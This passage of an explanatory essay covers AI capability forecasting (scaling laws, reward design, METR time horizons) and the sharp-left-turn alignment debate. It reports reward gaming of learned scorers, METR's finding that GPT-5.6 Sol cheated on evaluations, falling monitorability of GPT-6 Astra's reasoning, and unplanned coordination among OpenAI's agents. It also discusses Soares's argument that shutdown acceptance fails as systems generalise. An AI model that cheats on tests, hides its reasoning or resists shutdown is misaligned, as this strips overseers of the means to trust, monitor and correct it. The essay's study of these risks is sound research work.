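where L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, D is the quantity they increased, and K and L_inf are constants. For mathematics and code, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removes about 25% of the loss above the floor L_inf, doubling the tasks removes 16%, and doubling the attempts removes only 7%.

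An intuitive explanation is that another attempt at a familiar task adds little new information, while an unfamiliar set of tools forces the model to learn something more general. The three quantities also interact, since adding tasks barely helped when there were few environments.

He and colleagues tested 21 combinations of model, training method and type of work. In all of them, environments ranked first by scaling exponent, tasks second and attempts last. The sizes of the exponents varied, and the researchers claim only that the order is general. They report that a recipe based on these results was up to 1.7 times as efficient as the common practice of adding attempts. As with the harnesses and training datasets in earlier experiments, the order of the options was easier to predict than the size of the gain.

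Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) at Apple made a more precise forecast in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. They built 64 artificial apps, such as shops and messaging services, and generated about 459,000 tasks in them. They trained 849 models on different selections of these tasks and tested them on benchmarks with other tools and tasks. They set aside the quarter of the runs that used the most compute and predicted the results of those runs from the rest. Some of the runs they set aside used 16 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.0285 on a normalised score, compared with 0.1706 for a formula that counted only tasks and ignored the variety of apps and data.

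The forecast concerned unfamiliar tasks and covered nearly as large an increase in compute as Patel and colleagues' longest forecast of benchmark scores during pretraining. It suggests that knowing how training data was designed can make a forecast much better. But Szot and colleagues trained their models to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, because running reinforcement learning for every selection would have taken too much compute. Imitation gives a model fewer chances to find a strategy that nobody has seen, and such discoveries seem to be the hardest part of interactive training to forecast.

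### Rewarding steps or answers

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of the step-by-step supervision that Ought proposed is a process reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with an outcome reward, which is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 if not. A process reward adds up a score for each of the T steps:

R_process = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

An outcome reward is cheap wherever a reliable checker exists, but it gives no indication of which step went wrong.

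Early comparisons used school and competition mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that feedback on outcomes and feedback on steps led to similar numbers of correct final answers, and that outcome feedback needed less labelling. Getting the reasoning itself right required feedback on steps or a learned imitation of it. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, found that supervising steps could also improve performance. OpenAI released a large set of step labels, PRM800K, with the paper.

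More recently, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained small language models with the two rewards mixed in different proportions and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Before this training, 33.1% of final answers were correct. The last column of the table shows the results a forecaster would expect from a straight line between those for pure outcome and pure process rewards.

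| Share of the reward based on steps | Correct answers | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.8% | – |
| 10% | 49.3% | 54.7% |
| 50% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 63.7% | – |

Rewarding steps alone scored ten points higher than rewarding answers alone. But adding a small step reward to the answer reward lowered the score, whereas a straight line between those two results would give a slight improvement. With 1,319 test questions, each score has a sampling error of up to about ±2.7 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though variation between training runs might.

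In another experiment, a small share of step reward had the opposite effect. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports that outcome rewards alone made models worse than before at abductive reasoning (inferring a likely explanation from evidence). Basing 20% of the reward on steps reversed the decline. The two experiments used different tasks and reward formulas, so both results may be right, but together they show that the effect of a small change to the reward would be hard to predict.

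Supervising steps has also helped agents that analyse data. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), agents trained with step rewards scored 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another, beating agents trained only on outcomes. The paper attributes the gain to exploration. With outcome rewards alone, the variety of the model's choices, measured as entropy, fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps and the reward stopped rising. With step rewards, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising. However, when Khatri and colleagues compared two runs with nearly identical entropy, the one with larger batches did much better on other benchmarks. Entropy may therefore help explain why a run stalled without reliably predicting how well another will do.

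Step rewards also depend on who or what scores the steps. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that bonuses for good-looking steps can favour fluent solutions with wrong answers. A survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, reports that the benefits vary between tasks, that models can earn high rewards for trivial patterns, and that the models that score steps often score them too highly. It also reports that outcome rewards tend to make training more stable. These findings complicate the view that supervising the process gives a system less opportunity to game its measure of success, because the system can also game a learned scorer.

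He and colleagues come closest to a general estimate. In their experiments, switching from outcome rewards to rewards for several checkable steps had the same effect as collecting 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts. Loss falls slowly as attempts increase, with an exponent of 0.11, so the switch removes only about 4–8% of the loss above the floor. A laboratory could use this as a rough forecast for similar agents, but would not have predicted a ten-point gain on GSM8K from it.

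### Networks made of experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Each token uses only a small share of the model's parameters, so the model needs less compute than an ordinary ("dense") network of the same total size. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on the usual pretraining objective, without giving any expert a particular job.

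Because the result of this training is a loss, researchers can fit scaling laws to it. In 2022, Clark and colleagues at DeepMind proposed

log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters used for each token, and E is the number of experts. The constant b is negative, so more experts reduce the loss, but c is positive, so they help less as N grows. Once log N reaches −b/c, extra experts stop helping. On this law, the benefit of the structure would eventually disappear as models grew.

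Two years later, Krajewski and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the advantage over dense models grows with scale. Clark and colleagues had trained all their models on the same amount of text, whereas Krajewski and colleagues varied the amount and also allowed smaller, more numerous experts. The conclusion depended on the training setup, as it had with Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size. Scaling laws can describe structured networks as well as dense ones, but they can be misleading for the same reason.

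Reinforcement learning on a mixture-of-experts model can also follow a predictable curve. Khatri and colleagues trained Scout, a Llama 4 model with 16 experts, and forecast its pass rate at 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000. The later results stayed close to the curve. Scout's fitted ceiling was 0.710, compared with 0.645 in the longest run of the 8-billion-parameter model. But Scout is also much larger, so the comparison does not show how much the experts contributed.

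The experts in a mixture-of-experts model rarely specialise in ways that people would recognise. When Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious division by subject, although the router often sent particular kinds of token, such as the indentation in computer code, to the same experts. Researchers who studied OLMoE, an open model released later that year, found clearer specialisation in certain subjects and words. In both cases, people discovered what the experts did by studying the finished model, so an engineer could not have met the telescope analogy's requirement of writing a test for each expert in advance.

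Developers can give experts clearer roles by training them separately. For FlexOlmo, released in 2025, the Allen Institute for AI started from a shared public model, trained experts on different datasets, and combined them without further joint training. This allowed data owners to add or remove their own expert. The combined model did better on average than the public model alone. Knowing which data each expert was trained on helps to explain a gain on a related task, but the developers still had to test the combined model to find out how large the gain was.

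### Models designed to be interpretable

Some researchers constrain a network during training so that people can understand its internal workings. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code with most of the connections removed. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights (the strengths of the connections) to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models.

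They then looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a network that could perform a simple task. Across 20 tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. One model needed only nine connections to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One part detected the opening mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a third copied that information to the end of the text.

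Gao and colleagues used a circuit in a model to predict the model's mistakes. The model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another. The circuit averaged a bracket signal over all the preceding text, rather than counting the opening brackets, and checked whether the result was high enough. In a simplified calculation, one opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.10, while two in 40 tokens give 0.05, so a long nested list can look less nested than a short flat one.

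The researchers correctly predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it close a flat list twice. Dense models of similar ability made the same kind of mistake. The evidence on structure contains few other successful forecasts that came directly from an explanation. But this forecast was about how an existing model would behave, and it didn't indicate what a larger model could do.

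Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, for both training and use. Removing more connections makes a model of a given size easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They studied three circuits closely, chosen because they seemed simple, and each still took a researcher about a day to analyse. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up paper, reports that people could explain many of the remaining weights individually, which was not true of dense models, although one weight may play different roles in different circuits.

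Guide Labs, the company that developed Steerling-8B, takes a less drastic approach. It places a module just before the model's output that divides the internal representation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k contains concepts from a library of more than 33,000 human-labelled concepts, u contains concepts that the model discovered, and ε is the remainder. The output layer only adds these contributions, so developers can calculate exactly how much each one contributed to a prediction. They learn much less about how the rest of the network arrived at those concepts.

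Madsen and colleagues had already predicted Steerling-8B's loss from smaller models. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) applies the same idea to four measures of the module itself: how accurately it detects concepts, how well it separates labelled concepts from discovered ones, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how closely the learned concepts match their labels. For each measure m, the company fitted

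m(P, D) = e ± (A_P·P^(−α) + A_D·D^(−β))

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and e is the value the measure approaches with scale. Larger models were better at detecting and separating concepts, while more training text brought the concepts closer to their human labels. Using parameters and tokens separately explained 62–94% of the variation between models, compared with 49–75% for total compute.

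Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B came close to the forecasts from simpler, compute-only curves on three of the four measures and did better than forecast on the fourth. This is the company's account of its own models, and the company doesn't report how much capability a model loses by including the module. It also trained the models to have the features being measured, so a good score doesn't show that people can use the concepts to anticipate the model's mistakes in the way that Gao and colleagues did with the brackets. Still, if other researchers confirm the results, developers could estimate before training how well such a module will work, as well as the model's loss.

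## The record of released models

Few outside researchers can afford to train a series of large models, but they can study the models that companies have already released. They collect the models' scores, fit a relation between those scores and another variable, such as training compute, and check whether the relation holds for later models. This covers many more models than one laboratory could train, but the researchers don't control how the models are trained. Developers who use more compute usually change their data and training methods too, so a curve fitted to their models describes the combined effect of compute, data and methods.

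### Predicting one score from others

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied 77 models from 21 families. Models in a family share a recipe but differ in size. Scores on eight standard benchmarks tended to rise and fall together. A single measure, roughly a weighted average of all eight, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores between models, and three measures explained about 97%.

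Within each family, this general measure rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the slopes varied a great deal. Ten times as much compute added 0.52 units in Meta's Llama 2 family and only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from the same company. Ruan and colleagues therefore used two equations:

S = θ_f·log C + ν_f

y = σ(β·S + α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

S stands for a model's general capabilities and C for its training compute. The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between model families. The second equation converts S into a score y on a particular task, using constants α and β that are the same for every family. Researchers can skip the first equation by estimating S from ordinary benchmarks, which is useful when a company keeps its training compute secret.

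Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent.

| Task | Error when predicting from compute | Error when predicting from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
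| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

They also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that the curves held. Few researchers in this field have registered their forecasts like this. But to use the curves, a forecaster needs the new model's scores on other benchmarks, so the model must already exist.

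Ruan and colleagues also forecast gains from two simple kinds of structure, chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency. In self-consistency, a model writes several solutions and gives the most common answer. They fitted separate curves for models with and without each method, using models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2. The next table gives values from the fitted curves for the GSM8K mathematics problems. Compute here means the amount that a Llama 2 model would need to be equally capable.

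| Equivalent compute | Direct answer | With chain of thought | Gain | Further gain from five-sample self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2% | 3% | Under 1 point | Under 1 point |
| 10^23 | 7% | 19% | 12 points | 4 points |
| 10^24 | 18% | 64% | 46 points | 11 points |

According to the paper, stronger models followed these curves closely. This is good evidence that gains from structure can be predictable, even when they are tiny in small models and large in big ones. But the forecast needed results from dozens of models, and both methods are much simpler than a team of agents or a harness with its own memory.

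The method also gave encouraging results for agents. On AgentBench, it predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from weaker models with a typical error of 1.5 points. On another benchmark, AgentBoard, it missed GPT-4's score by six points. These forecasts cover the effect of putting a better model into an agent, not the effect of improving the agent around the same model.

### The best scores at each level of compute

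In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a developer could hope to reach with a given compute budget. They used about 5,000 existing results and evaluated more than 2,000 additional models. Most of these models had gone through post-training, which follows the main training run and uses instructions, examples or rewards.

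The researchers estimated a boundary that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should stay below, rather than fitting the average. They avoided using the single highest score because one unusual model can set it. For example, a model called "Benchmaxx", built on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, scored 83% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. They did not investigate why, but they mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked test questions as possible causes of such results.

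The boundary is an S-shaped curve:

q(z) = y_0 + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b·z)))

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the compute used in the main training run, y_0 is the lowest value of the boundary, L is its total rise, and a and b set where and how steeply it rises. To fit it, Zhang and colleagues minimised a smooth version of the "pinball" loss. For a model with score y, this is

0.98·(y − q) if the model is above the boundary

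0.02·(q − y) if it is below

A model one point above the boundary therefore counts as much as 49 models one point below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data.

The study divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, from mid-2022 to March 2025, and used the boundary from each period to predict the next. The table gives estimates for 10^24 operations, based on all four periods together, and shows how well the boundaries held up over time.

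| Benchmark | Type of task | Boundary at 10^24 operations | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Some drift |
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning | 70% | Within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 56% | Within 2 points |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% | Within 2 points |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Within 2 points |

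"Within 2 points" refers to coverage error, the difference between the share of new models below the boundary and the intended 98%. The absolute error averaged 2.2 points over all six tasks, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that predicted the same boundary for every model regardless of compute.

The 2-point result is less demanding than it sounds. At most 100% of models can be below a boundary, so even one that is far too high has a coverage error of only +2 points. Pinball loss does penalise a boundary that is too high, but only lightly. On that measure, the curve beat the baseline by about 21%. A simpler method, which groups models by compute and gives each group its own boundary, beat the baseline by 20%.

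The tests also covered only amounts of compute already seen in the earlier period. They show that knowledge about those amounts can remain useful for the next few months, but they provide little evidence about a model trained with ten times more compute than any before it. The boundary is also a poor guide to what a developer should expect from an ordinary attempt, since 98% of models should fall below it.

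Zhang and colleagues also checked the leaderboard's boundaries against models released up to March 2026. The boundaries generally stayed above the best new scores, except in mathematics. According to a separate curve based on size and release date, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose over the whole dataset from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this improvement may still be due to scaling, because newer models of a given size often train on more text.

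Post-training helped most on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the two benchmarks whose boundaries moved. On MMLU-Pro, models were already close to the boundary before post-training. Compute was therefore a better guide to what developers could achieve where most of the performance came from the main training run. This is weak evidence against the idea that structured development is more predictable, because it rests on two benchmarks and post-training covers much more than supervised steps and learning from interaction.

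### The length of task that a model can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with a measure called the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators run each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then fit a logistic curve, which can be written as

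p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, reported that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

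These rates lead to very different forecasts. In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes. The table extends each trend from that estimate to September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 13 hours |
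| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 24 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 48 hours |

METR published its next major update in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including Astra, could complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the forecast based on the shortest record was the closest, and the forecast based on the longest record was too low by a factor of three. A forecaster in January had no obvious way to know that the recent, faster trend would continue. The comparison is also rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

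Individual estimates can be very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model could already solve some of the hardest tasks, so the test provided little information about its upper limit. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months could be a statistical artefact. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

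The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied even more. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model tested in the same basic harness. According to R&D World, Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual rule, but over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or roughly a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

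It is also unclear how far the trend applies to ordinary work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Programs can score the tasks, which involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences and says its agents do worse on messier tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, covers tests of more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Predictions based on the software trend would probably have been too high for these tasks.

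### An index of many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. The model behind the index is

score of model m on benchmark b ≈ σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as before, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Models that took different benchmarks can therefore share a scale, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap.

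The highest score on the index has followed nearly a straight line since 2024. In an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated its growth at about 15 points a year. Starting from GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025, that rate predicts about 166 points 13 months later, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The trend did continue, although I chose GPT-5 as the starting point after the result was known.

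As with time horizons, forecasts were accurate only if they extended the trend from the right period. The index grew only about half as fast before April 2024 as it did afterward. Extending the earlier rate from GPT-4's 126 points in March 2023 gives about 153 for September 2026, which is too low by nearly a year's progress at the current rate.

Companies also have models that they haven't released. In November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic's internal research after an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that public models alone can be read as showing one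 jump and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. A forecaster who relies on released models may therefore notice a change late.

### Why the trends don't separate scale from structure

Each new model in these records may have more training compute, better data, more reinforcement learning and a better harness. For example, Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives Astra's score on a computer-use test as 72.6%, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took 40 minutes per task instead of 75. Neither comparison shows how much of the improvement came from scaling.

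METR's measurements also include the effect of the harness. Its evaluators first try a model on a small set of tasks, choose a suitable harness and fix problems that seem unrelated to the model's ability. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says that most of the earlier models used the same harness, though METR modified it slightly for o1 and o1-preview. These choices help evaluators find out what a model can do, but some of the improvement over time may come from the harness. This could matter a lot, given how much Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on its harness.

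The Capabilities Index also cannot show whether the gains from scaling and from structure were each predictable. Its straight line could reflect steady gains from both, or faster gains from one that made up for slower gains from the other.

METR's report on Anthropic does more to separate the causes. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic using its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, so outsiders can't check it.

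Even if METR is right, the finding leaves much of the question open. With growth at 1.9 times its former rate, a little over half of current progress would have happened at the old rate, and METR's estimate does not show how much of that came from scaling and how much from structure. AI researchers could also have used their time to improve either one, for instance by finding better training data or a more efficient way to train a large model.

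### What experts expected

People who followed these developments closely often underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predictions, about several AI milestones. The table gives the average probabilities they assigned to results that models had reached by mid-2025.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
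|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better, but both groups thought each of these results was unlikely. A general underestimate of language models could explain all four errors, so they are weaker evidence of poor calibration than four separate mistakes would be. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

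Forecasts of the acceleration at Anthropic were also low. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. METR's central estimate was about 2 times as fast, although the low end of its range, 1.3 to 3, matches the top of Greenblatt's. None of these forecasters had to predict gains from scale and structure separately, so their errors don't show which was harder to predict.

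### Whether people can follow what the systems do

Structured systems might still give people more warning than a forecast does, because overseers can read the steps as the system takes them. This only works if those steps show what the model is actually doing.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had fallen. Monitorability is how well a person or another AI system can use a model's reasoning and actions to detect important features of its behaviour, such as an attempt to cheat. Business Standard also describes Astra as harder to monitor. A model can therefore become more capable while its written reasoning becomes less useful to its supervisors. Developers who rely on that reasoning need to measure its usefulness again for each new model.

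Someone reading one agent's work may also miss what happens between agents. In August 2026, METR reported that during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents had coordinated in ways nobody had planned. Drexler had warned of unintended behaviour like this among connected services.

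## What the evidence implies for a sharp left turn

Better forecasts of capability would give people more time to prepare for a sharp left turn, but they would not show whether a system will keep behaving as its developers intended once it becomes more capable.

### Soares's argument

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the alignment researcher Nate Soares guesses that some team will eventually build a system that generalises far beyond its training. He thinks it could master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. He compares this to humans reaching the Moon even though natural selection had never favoured good rocket engineers.

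Soares expects this because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares general capability to a well that a system slides into if training pushes it far enough. But a system can use general capability to pursue almost any goal, and he sees no similar force pulling its goals towards the ones its developers wanted.

His main evidence is again human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped people pass on their genes, including hunger and a desire for sex. When people became clever enough to understand this, they still pursued food and sex for enjoyment rather than to spread their genes, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without conceiving.

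Soares then imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its systems in video games and simulations. It teaches them to let certain characters remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. This works, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes much more general. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal, but its training to accept shutdown stops working, because almost any goal gives it a reason to stay switched on.

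Soares argues much less for why the change should be sharp. His only historical example is humans, who far surpassed other animals on measures such as airspeed and cargo capacity. He thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could be one route to a sharp change, but the change doesn't require it, since humans surpassed chimpanzees without knowing how to redesign their own brains.

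This argument doesn't require the gain in capability to be a surprise. If Soares is right, OpenMind's training would have failed even if the company had predicted the new system's abilities exactly. Evidence that capability is predictable therefore can't refute him, though predictability does affect how much warning people would get.

### What a forecast would change

In 2022 Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong divided the sharp left turn scenario into three main claims and two optional ones that would make it more dangerous. Krakovna later concluded that the scenario was a special case of a broader "consensus" account of AI risk, which depends on only some of these claims.

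| Claim | Role in the sharp left turn | Role in the broader account |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities generalise to many domains | Main claim | Needed |
| They generalise to all these domains at the same time | Optional | Not needed |
| They do so abruptly | Optional | Not needed |
| Alignment techniques that used to work fail during the transition | Main claim | Probably needed in a weaker form |
| People fail to prevent the transition or align the system in time | Main claim | Needed |

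In Krakovna's view, AI could be very dangerous even if its capabilities grew gradually. Her example of the weaker claim about alignment was that interpretability tools might miss deceptive reasoning in a more powerful system. She expected most such failures would not show that the techniques were fundamentally inadequate.

Forecasters can warn of capabilities that generalise far only if their forecasts cover tasks the system was not trained to do. Current forecasts of reinforcement learning are weakest on these tasks. Cheng and colleagues, for example, found that the same mathematics training improved planning in one model and worsened it in another.

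Abilities tend to improve together, at least on the benchmarks that Ruan and colleagues studied. This makes forecasting easier, because someone who predicts general capability has also predicted much of the change in specific abilities. But it also means people might have to deal with many new abilities at once.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that an abrupt transition could happen if one missing skill holds back many others. Suppose a system's success rate in each of ten fields equals its knowledge of that field multiplied by the reliability of its planning. Over several versions, its knowledge rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while its planning stays at 0.2, so its scores rise only from 12% to 16%. If a developer then raises its planning to 0.9, it scores 72% in every field. Forecasts made by extending the ten curves would be far too low. A forecaster who had measured knowledge and planning separately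 could have predicted the size of the jump, but not its timing.

This is a form of the overhang that worried Christiano, and a change to a harness could release it. Krakovna and colleagues say capabilities might start to generalise far through changes such as giving a model a memory, letting it write documents to itself, or having it search for better prompts. Developers already make such changes routinely, and one such change greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

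A capability forecast is least useful for judging the claim that alignment techniques will fail. A laboratory might know that its next system will complete 90% of a set of week-long tasks and still not know whether the system will let people shut it down. The laboratory could also track measures of alignment, but Soares expects these to improve before the turn and create a false sense of security. He is not reassured by the fact that language models answer moral questions as well as other questions, because a system can give the right answer without acting on it.

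Christiano is more hopeful, because developers can test many techniques on systems that are not yet dangerous. If a technique depends on understanding a model's internals, they can check whether they understand those of today's models. With a forecast, developers would know roughly how long they have for these tests, but they still would not know whether a technique that passed will work on the next system.

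Forecasts matter most for the claim that people will fail to intervene. Krakovna and colleagues say people might miss the transition because it is too fast or they aren't paying attention, or might notice it but make too little progress on alignment. An accurate forecast would make the transition harder to miss and leave more time for alignment research.

A laboratory could lose much of that time to a bad forecast. Anyone who extended METR's trend since 2019 from Claude Opus 4.5 would have expected models to manage week-long tasks about 20 months later. If the report about Astra is right, it took roughly nine months. A laboratory that had planned its safety work around that trend would have had less than half the time it expected.

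Extra time also helps only if researchers spend it on the right problem. In a follow-up essay, Soares reviewed current research proposals and explained why he thought the field was neglecting the sharp left turn.

### Why human abilities grew so fast

Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argues that human capabilities grew quickly for a reason that does not apply to AI. Evolution changed genes slowly, while the brains those genes built learned much faster. But most of what an animal learned was lost when it died, and its offspring had to start again. Humans could pass on far more of their knowledge, so it began to accumulate, and the gain was large because almost everything individuals learned had previously been lost.

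AI training has no such waste to eliminate. It changes the network directly and keeps the results, and language models can absorb knowledge people have already written down. Developers also put most of their compute into one large training run, whereas a process more like evolution would spread it over millions of tiny models with slightly different designs. Pope thinks developers have already made the improvement that caused the human jump. In his view, a comparable jump in resources would mean a developer suddenly having 100,000 to a billion times as much compute as any before it, and he doesn't expect that.

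Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objects that explaining one development in human history is no reason to ignore evolution altogether, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from historical comparison. This objection is fair, and the human case still shows that a very rapid transition is possible. But if Pope has correctly explained why that transition was so fast, the human case gives much less reason to expect an equally rapid one in AI.

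Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. But in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he argues that for human knowledge to grow, people had to select good ideas and keep building on them, as well as pass them on. He imagines a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new data.

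AI systems can learn in this way when something outside them can check the results. A chess program can play against itself because the rules determine who has won, and a program that searches for proofs can use software to check them. Military strategy, law and running a business have no such check. People make progress in these fields partly by testing ideas against the world and partly through what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know. They can improve this sense with practice, even when nobody gives them the right answers.

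Pope does describe how AI might advance very quickly by gathering its own training data, for instance through rapid biological experiments. Byrnes takes this to mean that people could judge how far an AI system had moved beyond human knowledge by counting its new datasets and training runs. He thinks such a count would be badly misleading, because some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement. If he is right, a forecaster could track every input to a system's learning and still be surprised by what it discovered.

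The disagreement also affects how much anyone can learn from scaling laws. Byrnes points out that people today make nuclear weapons instead of stone tools, although their brains are much the same as those of people 100,000 years ago and nobody gave them better training data. He therefore treats open-ended autonomous learning as a different kind of improvement from scaling. He also distinguishes it from AI systems doing the research that human developers do now, which he compares to early humans breeding cleverer descendants.

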